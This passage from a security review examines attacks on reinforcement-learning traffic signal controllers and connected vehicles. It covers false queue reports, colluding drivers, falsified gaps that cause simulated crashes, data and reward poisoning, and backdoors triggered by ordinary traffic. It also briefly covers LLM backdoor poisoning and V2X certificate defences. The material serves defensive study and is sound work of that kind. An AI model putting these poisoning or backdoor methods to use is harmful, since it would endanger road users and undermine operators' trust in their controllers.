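| No attack | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random inflation, no knowledge of the model | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Always reports the maximum, no knowledge of the model | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Imitation trained on one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
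| Imitation trained on all approaches | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Full access to the weights, same limits on the error | 17.0 s (separate runs) | not reported |
| Full access to the weights, free to alter any number up or down | 56.4 s (separate runs) | not reported |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model and reported the longest queue allowed did at least as much damage as one with a trained imitation of the model. Using the real weights instead of the imitation made almost no difference. In the same set of separate runs, the attack scored 16.4 seconds with the imitation and 17.0 with the real weights, a difference within the noise.

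This happens because the limits on the error let the attacker change only two numbers, and only upward. A higher reported queue makes a green for that road more likely, so the most harmful report is usually the highest one, which an attacker can find without a model. The elaborate methods reached the same answer by computation. Keeping the model secret therefore gives a road agency very little protection from this attack.

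Saleh and colleagues describe random inflation as a failure, though it nearly doubled the mean wait. They attribute the weaker result to spreading the budget out instead of concentrating it. A simpler explanation also fits the results, as the number of vehicles the attacker invented seems to have mattered much more than the cleverness of the attack. If the random reports were spread evenly between zero and the maximum, they would average half the maximum, and random inflation with a budget of twenty did about as much harm (16.2 seconds) as the imitation attack with a budget of ten.

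The imitation did let the attacker choose between delaying everyone and favouring their own road, and it reached its result while falsifying about 77% of the decisions instead of all of them. An attack limited to moments when the controller seemed close to changing its decision acted on 4% of decisions and had no effect.

The last row of the table deserves more attention than Saleh and colleagues give it. They treat that attacker as unrealistic, which is right for a car at the roadside because it cannot rewrite reports from the other three roads. But an intruder in the control centre could rewrite them if the measurements pass through there on their way to the policy, and knowing the weights might help that intruder a lot.

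### Who waited longer

The attack's delays fell almost entirely on vehicles on the three approaches without false data. With up to ten invented vehicles per lane, their mean wait rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. The attacker's approach had a green light 46% of the time before the attack and 66% during it, or 72% when the limit on invented vehicles was higher.

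Saleh and colleagues also found that the delay arose because the lights stayed green too long for the wrong road. The controller had been changing phase at 82% of its decisions, and this fell to 54% at the lower budget and 42% at the higher one. The delay therefore did not come from more frequent changes, each of which adds three seconds of yellow.

A driver who did this to save time would gain only half a second, because waits on their road were already short. The attack makes more sense for somebody who wants to cause disruption. An engineer who looked only at the mean for the whole junction would notice that something was wrong, but would have to split the figures by road to find that one approach was doing unusually well.

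### How far the Cologne result reaches

The attack worked across a range of traffic levels. With 20% less traffic, the wait at the higher budget rose from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds, and with 20% more it rose from 8.3 to 26.3. The relative increase was largest when the roads were quiet, presumably because forty imaginary vehicles more easily outweigh a small number of real ones.

Saleh and colleagues repeated the main attack on five controllers trained separately from different random starting points. At the lower budget, every controller got worse and the mean wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, so the weakness is unlikely to come from one unlucky training run. The controller behind the headline figures was more vulnerable than most, as its wait tripled, while the average wait in this test roughly doubled. The test contradicts the paper's limitations section, where Saleh and colleagues write that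 all results use a single trained controller and leave this same test for later. The paper is a preprint submitted to the engineering association IEEE for possible publication.

These results come from a simulation of one junction with no defences. Saleh and colleagues mention no upper limit on how long one phase can stay green. On a real street, the cabinet controller would normally impose one, as I-SIG's hardware does. That would give the other three roads some relief, so the simulation may overstate the harm. But they did not falsify waiting times, and doing so could make the attack stronger.

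### Was the attacked controller still worth having?

Under attack, I-SIG appeared to do worse than no system at all, but the RL controller still did better than fixed-time signals. Saleh and colleagues report a mean wait of 38.9 seconds for fixed-time signals at the same junction, and the RL controller's was more than ten seconds shorter even with twenty fake vehicles per lane. Taken at face value, this would mean that a city is better off with an RL controller under constant attack than with a timer.

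These results do not show that the learned controller is the more robust of the two. The attack on I-SIG's default settings raised delay by about two thirds, while the attack in Cologne multiplied the mean wait by three to five. The learned controller's mean wait stayed below that of fixed timing only because it was less than one seventh of the fixed-time figure before the attack. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on whether 38.9 seconds is a fair result for fixed timing.

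There are several reasons for doubt. Saleh and colleagues do not give the timings behind the figure. The junction comes from RESCO, a collection of test cases that Ault and Sharon describe in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* and built from existing simulations of Cologne and Ingolstadt. RESCO's fixed timings come with the simulated city, so if Saleh and colleagues used those, the timings may not have been tuned for this junction running on its own. RESCO also provides two simple responsive controllers that do not learn. One gives the green to the movements with the most vehicles, and the other compares the queues on either side of the junction. Saleh and colleagues do not report a comparison with either controller, though both would have been tougher to beat.

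RL's lead over fixed timing in Cologne is also unusually large. Fixed timing was more than seven times as bad as RL there, but less than twice as bad in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*. In one scenario of an older study, *A Methodology for the Development of RL-Based Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers* (2021), the learned controller beat a plan calculated with a standard formula on travel time, but only equalled the best fixed plan and the actuated signals.

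Saleh and colleagues' measure of waiting may also widen the gap. They average over the vehicles present in the network, and a vehicle that waits longer is present for longer, so long waits count more than they would in a per-trip average. This tends to make a congested junction look worse.

In *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control*, Aharoni (2026) ran 240 simulations of a network with 81 signal plans in central Tel Aviv. At the highest traffic level, under a fixed plan with 60 seconds of green per cycle, vehicles spent 1,397 seconds per trip offered, including time waiting to enter the network. Shortening the green to 40 seconds reduced this to 473 without using sensors. The best responsive controller in the study was 72% better than the 60-second plan but only 18% better than the 40-second plan. The choice of settings could also reverse the ranking, as actuated signals were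 57% worse than the 60-second plan with one limit on the green and 71% better with another.

Vehicles in Aharoni's simulator lose almost no time when the light turns green, whereas real ones lose about two seconds. This makes short green phases look more efficient than they are. The study is also an independent preprint with invented traffic demand, so its percentages can't be applied to Cologne. However, its advice to retime the fixed plan before crediting a controller with the difference applies to any study of this kind.

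In Cologne, a fixed plan would have to be 30% better than 38.9 seconds to match the learned controller under the stronger attack, and 60% better to match it under the weaker one. A 30% improvement seems quite achievable with a well-chosen plan. One of 60% is less likely, although Aharoni's retiming achieved 66%. The attack probably wiped out a large part of the benefit of learning, but it seems that nobody yet knows whether it wiped out all of it. The attacker who could alter every number did wipe out all of it, because the resulting 56.4 seconds is worse than even the doubtful baseline.

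Unlike every controller in this comparison, a fixed plan takes no measurements, so false reports cannot change it. It has this advantage regardless of its average performance.

### Drivers who cheat together

A single attacker in Cologne gained almost nothing for themselves. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, studied drivers with more to gain. They simulated 493 vehicles on a Monaco network with 30 RL-controlled signalised junctions. Thirty randomly chosen vehicles colluded to shorten their trips. At each junction, a colluding vehicle could pose as up to ten vehicles, or as none.

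When everyone was honest, the members of the group waited 15.3 seconds on average. When they always claimed to be ten vehicles, this fell to 1.95 seconds. Qu and colleagues then used RL to train the members to coordinate, so that two who met at a junction would not compete for opposing green lights. Their average wait fell further, to 1.15 seconds.

Qu and colleagues emphasise that coordination cut the waiting time by another 41%, but the crude method had already achieved 94% of the total reduction, measured in seconds. This matches the Cologne result, where knowing the controller helped much less than being allowed to exaggerate.

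It also weakens their suggestion that agencies update the signal policy often. They reason that a group needs a long time to learn how to exploit a policy. Their training took about 3,000 simulated episodes, and they estimate that 1,000 would take at least a year on real roads. But a driver who always claims to be ten vehicles has nothing to learn, and a new policy would probably respond to the same exaggeration. Their other suggestions, strict certification of vehicles and detection of anomalous reports, also address this crude method.

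Members saved about 14 seconds of travel time each, while the other 463 drivers lost about 16 seconds each. In total, the other drivers lost roughly 18 seconds for every second members gained. The loss is less certain than the gain because other drivers' waiting times varied a lot between the five groups that Qu and colleagues sampled.

Larger groups saved more time in total but less per member, because more of them competed for the same lights, so selfish drivers would have some reason to keep the method to themselves. Anyone who sold it as a device or an app would instead have an incentive to spread it. Qu and colleagues did not test what happens when most drivers use it.

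### A false gap on the road

At a junction, false data can cause delays but not conflicting greens, which separate hardware prevents. A moving vehicle has less margin for error. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated nine automated cars driving in a single lane and gave the fifth car false information about the cars ahead. The cars followed a hand-written equation rather than a learned policy, but the equation's simplicity makes the effect of a false input easy to trace.

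When a car and the one in front travel at the same speed $v$, in metres per second, the equation sets its acceleration to

$$a = 0.73\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{10}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{2 + 1.5v}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

where $s$ is the gap in metres. The second term holds the car to its desired speed of 10 metres per second, and the third makes it keep its distance. At 8 metres per second, the terms balance when the gap is about 18 metres, and the car neither speeds up nor slows down. Now add 80 metres to the reported gap. The third term almost disappears, and the car accelerates at about 0.4 metres per second squared towards a vehicle 18 metres away.

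In the simulation, Silwal and colleagues added those 80 metres ten seconds after the start, and the fifth car ran into the fourth 53 seconds later. An error in the opposite direction caused only a short delay. When they made the cars ahead appear to travel at a tenth of their true speed, the fifth car slowed down and the car behind it reached the 600-metre mark 3.9 seconds late, but no cars crashed.

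The design already had some protection against the dangerous kind of error, in which a vehicle is reported too far away. Each car received data on three vehicles ahead, calculated a safe acceleration for each, and used the lowest. One such error would therefore have had little effect, provided the data on the nearest vehicle were correct, so Silwal and colleagues had to shift the reported positions of all three. The same rule offers no protection against a vehicle reported too close, since one such report is enough to make the car brake. Erring towards delay is usually right, but sudden braking on a busy road has risks that this simulation did not include.

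Silwal and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had compromised both the radio link and the car's own sensors. If only the radio link were compromised, the car could still measure the gap with those sensors. Their result is a worst case, and it is most useful for showing how much access an attacker would need to achieve it.

Attackers here also need plausible inputs. Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, modelled an attack in which a car under adaptive cruise control ignores the vehicles directly ahead and follows one farther away. They capped the false gap, because a very large one would not be believable, and kept acceleration within the vehicle's physical limits. Attacks within these limits can still cause harm. In the worked example above, the false gap is 98 metres, an ordinary distance between two cars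 on an open road.

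## How can training data or a trained model be poisoned?

When false data about queues and gaps stop arriving, a controller with frozen weights chooses normally again at its next decision. Poisoning, however, changes what the controller has learned, so the harm can continue long after the attacker has gone, even if every input is correct.

### Four kinds of corruption, and drift

An attacker can corrupt four different things. Each can pass for ordinary drift, which needs no attacker.

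| What the attacker corrupts | When | Effect on the controller | How drift differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in a dataset | Before training, or between one training run and the next | It fits traffic that never existed | The records are true, but traffic has changed since |
| Rewards | During training | It gets better at the wrong task | The reward still measures what the designers meant it to |
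| Behaviour under a trigger (a backdoor) | Usually before or during training | It works normally until the trigger appears | Performance falls in ordinary traffic, with no trigger |
| The model's weights | After training, in storage or during an update | It changes abruptly when the new file is installed | The weights stay the same |

The rows overlap because "backdoor" describes a result, while the other three describe what the attacker altered. An attacker can plant a backdoor with false records, false rewards or new weights. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, separates attackers who tamper with the training process from those who have no access to the training code and can only poison the data. At a road agency, a stranger may be able to get false data into a log, but only an insider, a supplier or a successful intruder can change the training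 code.

Some policies learn by imitating recorded decisions, as a rail traffic manager might learn from past dispatchers. These policies have no rewards to falsify, but Kalra et al. (2025) planted backdoors in them by making small, simple edits to the recorded demonstrations (*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*).

An attacker with write access to the stored model file can replace its weights without influencing training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) extends research on backdoors to models altered after training. A digital signature on the file would expose a swap, but not poisoning that happened before the supplier signed it.

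None of the publicly reported attacks on transport described earlier poisoned a controller's data or model, though poisoning could go unnoticed because a poisoned controller might just look badly tuned. The evidence on how poisoning works comes from theory, simulation and experiments on a few small robots.

### A problem inside a problem

To poison a dataset effectively, an attacker has to predict what the learner will make of it. Researchers write this as an optimisation problem with two levels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, give a version for transport models, which in slightly simplified notation is

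$$\min_{x \in X} \; \lVert S(x) - y^* \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert \le \delta, \qquad \text{where } S(x) = \arg\min_{y \in Y(x)} g(x, y)$$

The clean data are $\bar{x}$, the poisoned data are $x$, and $y^*$ is the model the attacker wants. The lower level, $S(x)$, is ordinary training. The learner searches the set $Y(x)$ that its designers allow and picks the parameters $y$ that give the smallest error $g$ on the data it has. At the upper level, the attacker looks for data that bring the trained model as close as possible to $y^*$. The attacker can change the data by at most a budget $\delta$ and must keep them within $X$, the set of plausible data. An attacker with no particular model in mind can instead push the trained model as far as possible from the one the clean data would have given.

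To solve such problems, attackers usually calculate how a small change in the data would alter the trained model, then change the data in the direction that helps them most. This is harder with transport models because they often contain hard limits, such as the shortest and longest permitted green in a model that predicts queues at a signal. Where a limit starts to apply, the trained model can respond differently to an increase in the data than to a decrease, so no single slope describes the response. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore calculate a separate slope for each direction, which shows that building physical limits into a model does not prevent poisoning. However, they assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the training data and the model, and they simulated the attack on a model that detects lane changes and does not control anything.

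A demand estimator can be simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a junction splits 90 seconds of green between two roads in every 100-second cycle, and one vehicle can leave every two seconds of green. In the rush hour, 20 vehicles arrive from the north and 30 from the east in each cycle, and this total of 50 is slightly more than the 45 that can leave. The controller divides the green in proportion to estimated demand, which gives the north 36 seconds and the east 54. Detectors at the stop lines then count 18 departures from the north and 27 from the east.

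Every four weeks, the system re-estimates demand on each road as the average rush-hour count over the last 20 weekdays. An average is the number with the smallest total squared difference from the records, so this is the lower-level problem:

$$S(x) = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{20} (x_i - y)^2 = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} x_i$$

Now suppose an attacker can tamper with the eastern detector on 10 of the 20 days, changing the count by up to 9 vehicles a cycle. The attacker hides 9 vehicles a cycle, because adding vehicles would be implausible when no more than 27 can pass in 54 seconds of green. The eastern average falls by 10 × 9 / 20, or 4.5, to 22.5, while the northern average stays at 18. At the next re-estimate, the north gets 40 seconds of green and the east gets 50.

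If eastern traffic had really been lighter on those ten days, the log would look the same, and the new split would be a reasonable response to drift. Nobody could distinguish poisoning from drift using these counts alone.

### When a controller learns from its own log

A controller's log depends on the controller's earlier decisions, because those decisions determined who got a green light, whereas the photographs used to train an image classifier do not depend on how an earlier version labelled them.

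Suppose the attacker in the example now leaves and the detectors work perfectly. In each cycle, 20 vehicles leave from the north during 40 seconds of green, and 25 leave from the east during 50 seconds. Four weeks later, the averages are 20 and 25. These are in the same proportion as 18 and 22.5, so the system again chooses 40 and 50 seconds, and the mistake remains even though every record is now true.

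It persists because a count at the stop line of a congested road depends on how much green time the road receives as well as on how many drivers want to pass. The eastern queue now grows by 5 vehicles a cycle instead of 3, which makes it 72 vehicles longer after an hour than it would otherwise have been. The northern queue, which used to grow by 2 a cycle, no longer grows. The junction lets the same number of vehicles through as before, so the attack has moved delay from one road to the other, at least until the eastern queue blocks another junction. If traffic became light enough for every vehicle to leave in the cycle in which it arrives, the counts would again reflect the true proportions of demand, and the next re-estimate would correct the split.

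RL adds another way for false data to get into training. A typical training record contains an observation, the action taken, the reward, and the next observation. A false queue reported while the controller is running can directly corrupt both observations and the reward, and it also influences the action because the policy responds to it. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when a learner calculates its own reward from what it observes, a false observation is enough to corrupt the reward.

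The Cologne controller's reward shows how this could work if a similar controller kept learning in the street. The reward depends on the change in total queue length, divided by 40. Twenty false vehicles would therefore lower it by 0.5 when they appeared and raise it by 0.5 when they vanished, with no effect while they stayed in place. A rise of 0.5 equals the whole reward in the earlier example, where real queues and waits both fell. If the false queue vanished just after the controller had chosen a bad phase, training would make the controller more likely to choose that phase in future.

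An intruder who could edit the stored records would have more freedom. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) place an attacker between the environment and the learner, where it alters the rewards and next observations. The attacker does not know how the environment works or which learning algorithm is used, but it knows which situations can follow which and substitutes only possible ones, so each altered record could have happened. An intruder could get much the same information from a stored traffic log, but Li, Zhang and Wu tested their method only in a maze.

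Controllers that learn only in simulation, like those in Cologne and Nashville, depend instead on the simulator, which someone else may have written. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a backdoor attack in which a malicious simulator alters the situations the learner encounters but not the rewards, so an agency that checked only the reward calculation would miss it. One of the test environments was a purpose-built "Intersection" task.

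### Triggers made of ordinary traffic

The closest experiment to a backdoor in a traffic controller is *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020), an attack on an automated car meant to prevent congestion. Earlier tests with real cars had shown that waves of braking and accelerating can appear without any obstacle when many people drive round a circular track, and that one automated car can smooth them out. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues worked entirely in the simulator SUMO, with 21 vehicles on a 230-metre circle. Their clean RL controller set the automated car's acceleration from its own movement and that of the car ahead, and removed the waves in about 50 seconds.

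To plant the backdoor, the researchers recorded 80,000 observations along with the clean controller's responses. They then added 800 observations paired with responses of the attacker's choice and retrained the model on the mixture. The trigger was a combination of two speeds and a gap that could easily occur in traffic. A driver in front of the automated car could produce it by slowing down slightly. In image research, by contrast, the trigger is often a conspicuous object such as a sticker.

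One trigger caused congestion by making the altered controller brake at 2.1 metres per second squared and then speed up again, when the clean controller would have accelerated very gently. Traffic waves returned within about 25 seconds, and some vehicles stopped completely.

The other attack caused a crash. The automated car was travelling at about 4 metres per second, roughly 2 metres behind a car going at about half that speed. The clean controller braked hard, while the altered one accelerated and hit the car in front a second later. The attack worked in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions. Based on the reported speeds, the impact would have been at about 9 kilometres an hour, which fits the motive Wang, Sarkar and colleagues had in mind, an insurance claim by the driver in front. A version of the attack on a two-lane circle also caused a crash.

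When no trigger was present, the altered controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one. It would therefore have passed an acceptance test based on average performance. Two detection methods developed for image classifiers also failed to separate the 800 planted samples from the genuine ones.

The attacker in this study had the genuine data and the working model, and gave the user an altered copy, so the study describes a malicious supplier or someone who has broken into one. A driver who could only send false reports could not have carried out the attack. Another weakness is that a trigger made of ordinary traffic can occur by accident. The comparison of rewards used runs with only three start times, so it gives little indication of how often a fleet of such cars would crash with no attacker present. Such crashes might also lead investigators to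 the backdoor.

More recently, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrated an RL backdoor on a physical robot, the small wheeled TurtleBot3, using triggers that an attacker can print. According to the paper, most earlier experiments used Atari-style games, or simple control tasks in which the attacker had full control over the observations.

### When can false rewards teach a chosen policy?

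A small error in the rewards can have only a limited effect on some learners. Huang and Zhu analyse a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Suppose the attacker falsifies the reward in the same way every time the same state and action recur. The learned values then shift by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \times \text{the largest falsification}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of each reward relative to the one a step earlier. With the Cologne controller's value of 0.99, the factor is 100, so errors of 0.01 in the rewards could shift a long-run value by at most 1. If the attacker's preferred policy would need a larger shift than that, the attack fails. This gives much less protection where two phases are almost equally good, because a tiny shift is then enough to reverse their order.

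*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether an attacker can teach a learner a particular policy with little change to its rewards. The attacker sees every decision but can change only the rewards. The attack succeeds if the learner follows the target policy in nearly every episode while the total size of the changes, averaged over all episodes, shrinks towards zero.

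The test applies to linear Markov decision processes, or linear MDPs. In these, a list of features $\phi$ describes each combination of state and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $\theta$. The probabilities of what happens next are linear in the features too. Leaving out the index for the step within an episode, the attacker looks for false weights $\theta^\dagger$ that solve

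$$\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger} \epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s, a) + \epsilon, \qquad \phi(s, \pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta^\dagger = \phi(s, \pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta$$

with a cap on the size of the weights. $Q$ is the long-run value of an action, and $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy. The inequality requires the target action to beat every other action $a$ by a margin $\epsilon$, in every state that the target policy visits. The equality leaves the reward for the target action unchanged. The attack is possible exactly when $\epsilon^*$ is greater than zero. It is cheap because the attacker pays only when the learner does something else, which becomes rarer as training goes on.

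Some poisoning attacks cannot succeed. Suppose a traffic signal can stay green for 10, 20 or 30 seconds, each decision is independent, and the learner assumes that reward changes in a straight line with the length of the green. An attacker can make the learner choose 30 seconds by tilting the line upwards, but cannot make it choose 20, because a straight line never has its highest point only in the middle. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such a case *intrinsically robust*. The protection comes from how the features relate to the attacker's target, so the learning algorithm needs no special defence.

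The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the environment fully and a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero as training continues. For an attacker who has to estimate the environment, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues construct a different attack, which works under further conditions. The amount of tampering it requires grows roughly as the number of episodes to the power of 3/4, so sixteen times as many episodes require about eight times as much tampering.

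They tried the test on three simulated control tasks: a car that has to climb a hill, a running robot and a pendulum. None of these is linear, so they first trained a model to describe each task in approximately linear terms. The victim learned the attacker's policy in 97 to 100% of the cases where the test predicted success, and the attack failed in 88 to 93% of the cases where the test predicted failure.

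These figures are less reassuring for a traffic engineer than they look. The same task could be classed as vulnerable in one training run and robust in another, depending on the linear description that run produced. The paper concludes that the test predicts attacks in the original environments, but it says earlier that this may not be guaranteed. "Robust" also means only that a successful attack would require more tampering as training goes on. This is an obstacle for an attacker who has to create each false reward by manipulating traffic reports, but much less of one for an intruder who can rewrite a whole column of the log at once.

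### One bad participant in shared training

Vehicles or junctions can also train a model together without pooling their data, through federated learning. A server sends the current model to all participants, each participant computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates into the next model. The server never receives the underlying data, so it cannot check it directly.

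With simple averaging, one participant can have a large influence. If nine vehicles report that a weight should go up by 1 and a tenth reports that it should go down by 19, the average is −1 and the weight moves the wrong way. Taking the median would defeat this crude attack, but an attacker who knows the rule can choose less extreme values.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, tested four standard ways of combining model updates for automated cars on a simulated highway. Without an attack, all four had a no-collision rate of 100%. Three kinds of poisoning cut the rate to between 7% and 14% in every case but one. The method that discards the most extreme values before averaging stayed at 100% against one attack, but fell to 7% against another that adapted to the defence.

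A car that trained alone, with the same method for steadying its updates, reached 89%, far better than the cars that shared their training under attack. The attackers in this experiment knew the rule for combining updates and saw what every other vehicle sent, which is more than someone with a single hacked car would normally know.

Poisoned updates can reduce a shared model's overall accuracy or change its predictions only when a trigger is present. Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used both attacks against a model that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles. The first used updates designed to look harmless. Common defences failed to stop the trigger-based attack.

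An attacker might be able to poison a shared policy without touching the updates. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, corrupting what one participant experiences in a single round can lower the policy's performance. The participant follows the protocol correctly but unknowingly sends a harmful update. If several junctions trained a shared policy on their own traffic, false vehicles at one junction could affect the others in this way.

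A single vehicle may also send more than one false update. *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (2021) considers cars that train a model through a roadside unit. A malicious car repeatedly enters and leaves the unit's range and sends a false update on each visit.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

The best-known recent result concerns only language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly the same, even though the largest model had over 40 times as much training text as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that larger datasets would require more poisoned documents.

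Nobody seems to have shown the same for a traffic controller. *Stop-and-Go* argues that the number of trigger samples does not depend on how much data the clean controller needs, but its proof concerns how many samples it takes to describe the trigger accurately. It does not show that 800 trigger samples would still be enough among 8 million genuine samples.

Studies of control tasks usually report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. *CS-GBA* (2026) plants a backdoor in offline RL for simulated robots by poisoning 5% of the data, where an earlier method needed 10%. Demontis and colleagues cite 10 to 20% for triggers that resemble normal observations. *Stop-and-Go* used such triggers but needed only about 1%, probably because its attacker wrote the desired action into the training data, which is more direct than influencing the action through rewards.

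These percentages may continue to fall. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* describes methods that poison only the moments that most influence what the policy learns. Much of that earlier work used games, so lower percentages there may not apply to a junction.

A junction that logs a decision every ten seconds records about 259,000 decisions in a month. One per cent of the month's records covers a little over seven hours of traffic, 5% covers a day and a half, and 10% covers three days. An attacker with a compromised detector or on-board unit could falsify observations for that long without much trouble. For a backdoor like the one in *Stop-and-Go*, the attacker would also have to choose the recorded actions, which requires access to the log itself.

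## What do authentication and encryption protect, and what do they leave open?

Authentication can stop many of the attacks described so far, because they work only if a controller accepts data or commands from someone who has no right to send them. It is much less effective against a car owner who sends false reports through the car's own approved radio unit, as in the simulated attack on the I-SIG junction system. Encryption does not prevent this either, because it keeps reports secret without checking whether they are true.

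### The life of a signed message

In the United States, vehicle messages follow a security standard called IEEE 1609.2. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the system that supplies the credentials, called certificates. A certificate is a small file in which a trusted authority confirms that a public key belongs to an approved device. A set of such authorities is called a public key infrastructure (PKI). The vehicle PKI would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles, whereas the largest PKI its designers knew of, for payment cards, issued fewer than 10 billion.

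A car's on-board unit enrols in a secure setting at the start of its working life. It receives the certificates of the authorities it should trust, along with an enrolment certificate that works like a passport. The authorities give enrolment certificates only to certified types of device. The unit then uses its enrolment certificate to request the certificates it will need on the road.

Those are called pseudonym certificates, and they contain no number plate or other real-world identifier. Each is valid for a week. A car has at least 20 for the same week and switches between them, perhaps every five minutes, so that people listening in two places cannot easily tell they heard the same car. That makes at least 1,040 certificates a year, each with its own pair of keys.

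Creating and uploading so many keys would be hard work for a small device with a poor connection, so the designers found a way to derive them all from one. Let $G$ be a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying $G$ by a secret number $a$ is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover $a$ from the result on an ordinary computer. The car sends a single public key, $aG$, and a function $f$ that turns a counter $i$ into a random-looking number. A registration authority uses these to prepare many requests, and a separate issuing authority adds a random number $c_i$ to each:

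$$\text{public key}_i = aG + f(i)\,G + c_i G, \qquad \text{private key}_i = a + f(i) + c_i$$

Only the car knows $a$, so only the car can calculate the private keys. The registration authority knows which car made the request but cannot recognise the finished certificates, because the issuing authority has changed the keys and encrypted the result for the car. The issuing authority sees the certificates but receives the requests shuffled with those of other cars, so it does not know which car each certificate is for. An insider would need help from a second organisation to track a car.

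On the road, the car broadcasts its time, position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second. The on-board unit calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the message and the certificate, then signs the hash with the private key that matches the certificate. Including the certificate in the hash prevents an attacker from attaching their own certificate to another car's signed message.

A roadside unit that receives the message checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates up to a root authority it trusts. It also confirms that the certificate is valid this week and has not been revoked. According to USDOT training material, the certificate lists what its holder may send, so an ordinary car cannot use its certificate to request a green light as an ambulance. The roadside unit should also reject messages with old timestamps, because an attacker could otherwise record a genuine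 report from a queueing car and replay it when the road is empty.

These checks take processing time. If 100 cars are in range and each broadcasts ten times a second, the roadside unit receives 1,000 signatures a second. Checking them all would use a tenth of one processor core if each check took a tenth of a millisecond, and the whole core if each took a millisecond. A unit that fell behind would give the controller stale data. But a controller that decides every ten seconds does not need all 100 messages that each car sends in that time, so the unit could check a few from each car and discard the rest unread.

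### Why the broadcasts are not encrypted

Every nearby vehicle and roadside unit must be able to read a safety broadcast immediately, including those that have had no previous contact with the sender. If the sender encrypted it, all of them would need the key, and an eavesdropper could get the key by buying a car. Encryption would add computation and delay without keeping the message secret.

The pseudonym certificates protect drivers' privacy instead, but only partly, because someone able to record every message from a car could still follow it from one position to the next. Brecht and colleagues recommend encryption for messages between particular parties. Some roadside units have certificates with an extra public key, which a car can use to send them encrypted data.

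### Revoking a car's certificates

When the authorities discover that a car is sending false reports, its unit may hold 3,120 certificates, enough for the next three years at 20 a week. Listing all of them for every misbehaving car would make the revocation list enormous.

The American design solves this with a chain of secret seeds. Two separate organisations, called linkage authorities, each choose a random starting seed for the car and calculate a new one every week:

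$$s_i = H(\text{id} \,\|\, s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the seed for week $i$, $\text{id}$ identifies the linkage authority, $\|$ means that one string follows the other, and $H$ is a hash function that is easy to calculate forwards but practically impossible to reverse. For each certificate $j$ in that week, the system combines the two authorities' seeds into a linkage value:

$$L_{i,j} = P(s_i^{(1)}, j) \oplus P(s_i^{(2)}, j)$$

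The function $P$ produces random-looking bits, and $\oplus$ combines the two results bit by bit. The certificate contains $L_{i,j}$, which means nothing to anyone without the seeds.

To revoke the car from week $i$, the authorities publish both seeds for that week. Every receiver can then calculate the linkage values for that week and all later ones, and reject the car's certificates that carry them. Nobody can use the seeds to calculate the values for earlier weeks, so the car's past journeys stay private. The two seeds take up 32 bytes, compared with about 28,000 for 3,120 linkage values of 9 bytes each.

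The list still has to reach the receivers and fit in their storage. Brecht and colleagues require devices to have room for at least 10,000 entries. If the authorities revoked one car in a thousand, a car with that minimum could store only one in thirty of the entries. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls frequent large updates impractical for moving vehicles. *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) explores ways to send each vehicle only the entries relevant to its trip.

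This is easier for a junction, because a roadside unit can hold a large list and usually has a permanent connection. The junction is mainly exposed before anyone identifies the car. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) suggests, for vehicles in general, that contact with the authorities once or a few times a day would shorten this period, but even one hour leaves 360 decisions open to attack at a junction like the one in Cologne.

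### The European scheme

Europe uses its own version of the same certificate format, with some different names. The American pseudonym certificate corresponds to the European "authorization ticket", according to ISO/TC 204's *ITS Cybersecurity Controls*, a guide from the international standards committee for transport systems. In Europe, a central trust list manager publishes the root authorities that all participants should accept. In the American design, several "electors" vote to add or remove a root authority.

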